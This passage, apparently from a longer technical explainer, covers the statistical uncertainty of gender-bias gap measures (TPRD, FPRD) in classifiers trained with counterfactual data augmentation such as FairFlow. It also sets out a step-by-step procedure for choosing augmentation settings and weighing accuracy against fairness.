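$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_{a'}(1-p_{a'})}{n_{a'}}}$$

For the roughly 250 toxic comments per gender in FairFlow's test, and a true positive rate of 0.9 for both groups, the standard error is

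$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{250}} \approx 0.027$$

A 95% interval extends about 0.053 either side of the measured gap. Tokpo and Calders reported a TPRD of 0.005 for FairFlowV1 and 0.040 for FairFlowV2, so both are compatible with a true gap of zero. Even a perfectly equal classifier would show an average absolute gap of about 0.021 on samples of this size, so FairFlowV1's gap is smaller than such a classifier would usually show.

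A larger test set helps, though slowly:

| Positive cases per gender | Standard error of TPRD | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.027 | ± 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | ± 0.026 |
| 1,800 | 0.010 | ± 0.020 |
| 7,200 | 0.005 | ± 0.010 |

The biographies had about 1,000 positive cases per gender. At that sample size, the drop in TPRD from 0.133 without augmentation to 0.044 with FairFlowV1 is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Plain word swapping reached 0.055, which is close enough to FairFlowV1's result that the difference could easily be due to chance.

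When the groups differ in size, the smaller one causes most of the uncertainty. In the earlier surgeon example, with 50 women and 200 men, the women contribute 88% of the variance, so doubling the number of men would barely reduce it.

Testing two classifiers on the same comments makes the comparison more precise, because only the comments on which they disagree affect the difference between their gaps. The paper does not report how often the two FairFlow classifiers disagreed. If they disagreed on 2% of the toxic comments, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.013, and the difference of 0.035 would be convincing. If they disagreed on 5%, the standard error would be 0.020 and the result would be doubtful.

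A paired test of two trained classifiers still does not measure how much their results would change with another random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Suppose TPRD varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. With five runs per setting, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.013 from this source alone. A difference of 0.035 could again be distinguished from this variation, but one of 0.01 could not.

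### A procedure for choosing a setting

The following steps reduce the risk of choosing a setting for the wrong reason:

1. **Fix the goal before seeing results.** The developer chooses the task, the groups, the kind of error that matters and the lowest acceptable accuracy. A target of equal treatment also differs from a target of matching real-world proportions. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) treats these as separate goals and trains a different model for each. Since reducing one bias can worsen another, as Chand and colleagues found, the developer should also set limits for biases that are not the target.
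2. **Vary one control at a time.** Four controls, such as the word list, the discriminator's weight, the filter's threshold and the length of training, with three values each, give 9 settings this way and 81 in every combination. The comparison should include the untreated model and one trained on unswapped text. Controls can interact, as the filter and the discriminator may have done in MBCDA, so the best values need a final test together.
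3. **Plot bias against each cost separately.** One graph shows bias against task accuracy, another bias against language ability. A developer can measure a model after every pass through the data, as Parihar and colleagues did, and get several points from one training run.
4. **Discard settings that another setting beats on every measure.** The differences should be larger than chance would produce.
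5. **Have people read a sample.** At least two readers, who do not know which setting produced a text, check whether the gender changed throughout, whether the facts and the label still hold, and whether the English is natural. If they find no errors in 100 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. They should also read some texts that the filter discarded.
6. **Repeat the remaining settings with several seeds, then test the chosen one on new data.** If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best-looking one will seem about 0.03 better than it is.

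FairFlow's results show how the fourth step works and where it fails. On the biographies, FairFlowV1 beat both plain word swapping and the generator trained on unrepaired swaps on perplexity, transfer accuracy, TPRD, FPRD and task accuracy, so only FairFlowV1 and FairFlowV2 remain. FairFlowV2 beats FairFlowV1 only on perplexity, but it scores below even the human originals, so its lower perplexity may not mean its text is more fluent.

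The same rule discards nothing on the comments. Plain swapping has the best transfer accuracy, the unrepaired generator the best FPRD, FairFlowV1 the best TPRD and accuracy, and FairFlowV2 the best perplexity. The unrepaired generator leads FairFlowV1 on FPRD by 0.005, or about one comment. Each noisy measure a developer adds makes it more likely that every setting will be best on at least one, so it is better to choose two or three measures in advance.

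It also helps to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. Abdullah X counted two groups as equally treated only if the whole interval for the difference between them lay within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. Five of the eight models passed. Two others showed no detectable favouritism, but their intervals were too wide to rule out a difference larger than that margin. The same test can show that a setting's loss of accuracy is negligible, whereas a statistically insignificant loss is not enough to show this.

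The choice between the remaining settings depends on what the model is for. Damage to language ability matters more in a model that writes text than in one that only sorts biographies. Two developers of hate speech filters could reasonably weigh FPRD and TPRD differently, depending on whether they worry more about censoring people by wrongly flagging their comments or about leaving people exposed to abuse the filter misses.

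Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 biographies, including 1,000 of women who are suited to a job. One setting is 92% accurate and finds 850 of these women. Another is 91% accurate and finds 880, with no change for suitable men. The second setting therefore finds 30 more qualified women but wrongly recommends 130 more people. That trade-off may be acceptable if a recruiter reads every recommendation, but probably not if the system sends out job offers automatically.
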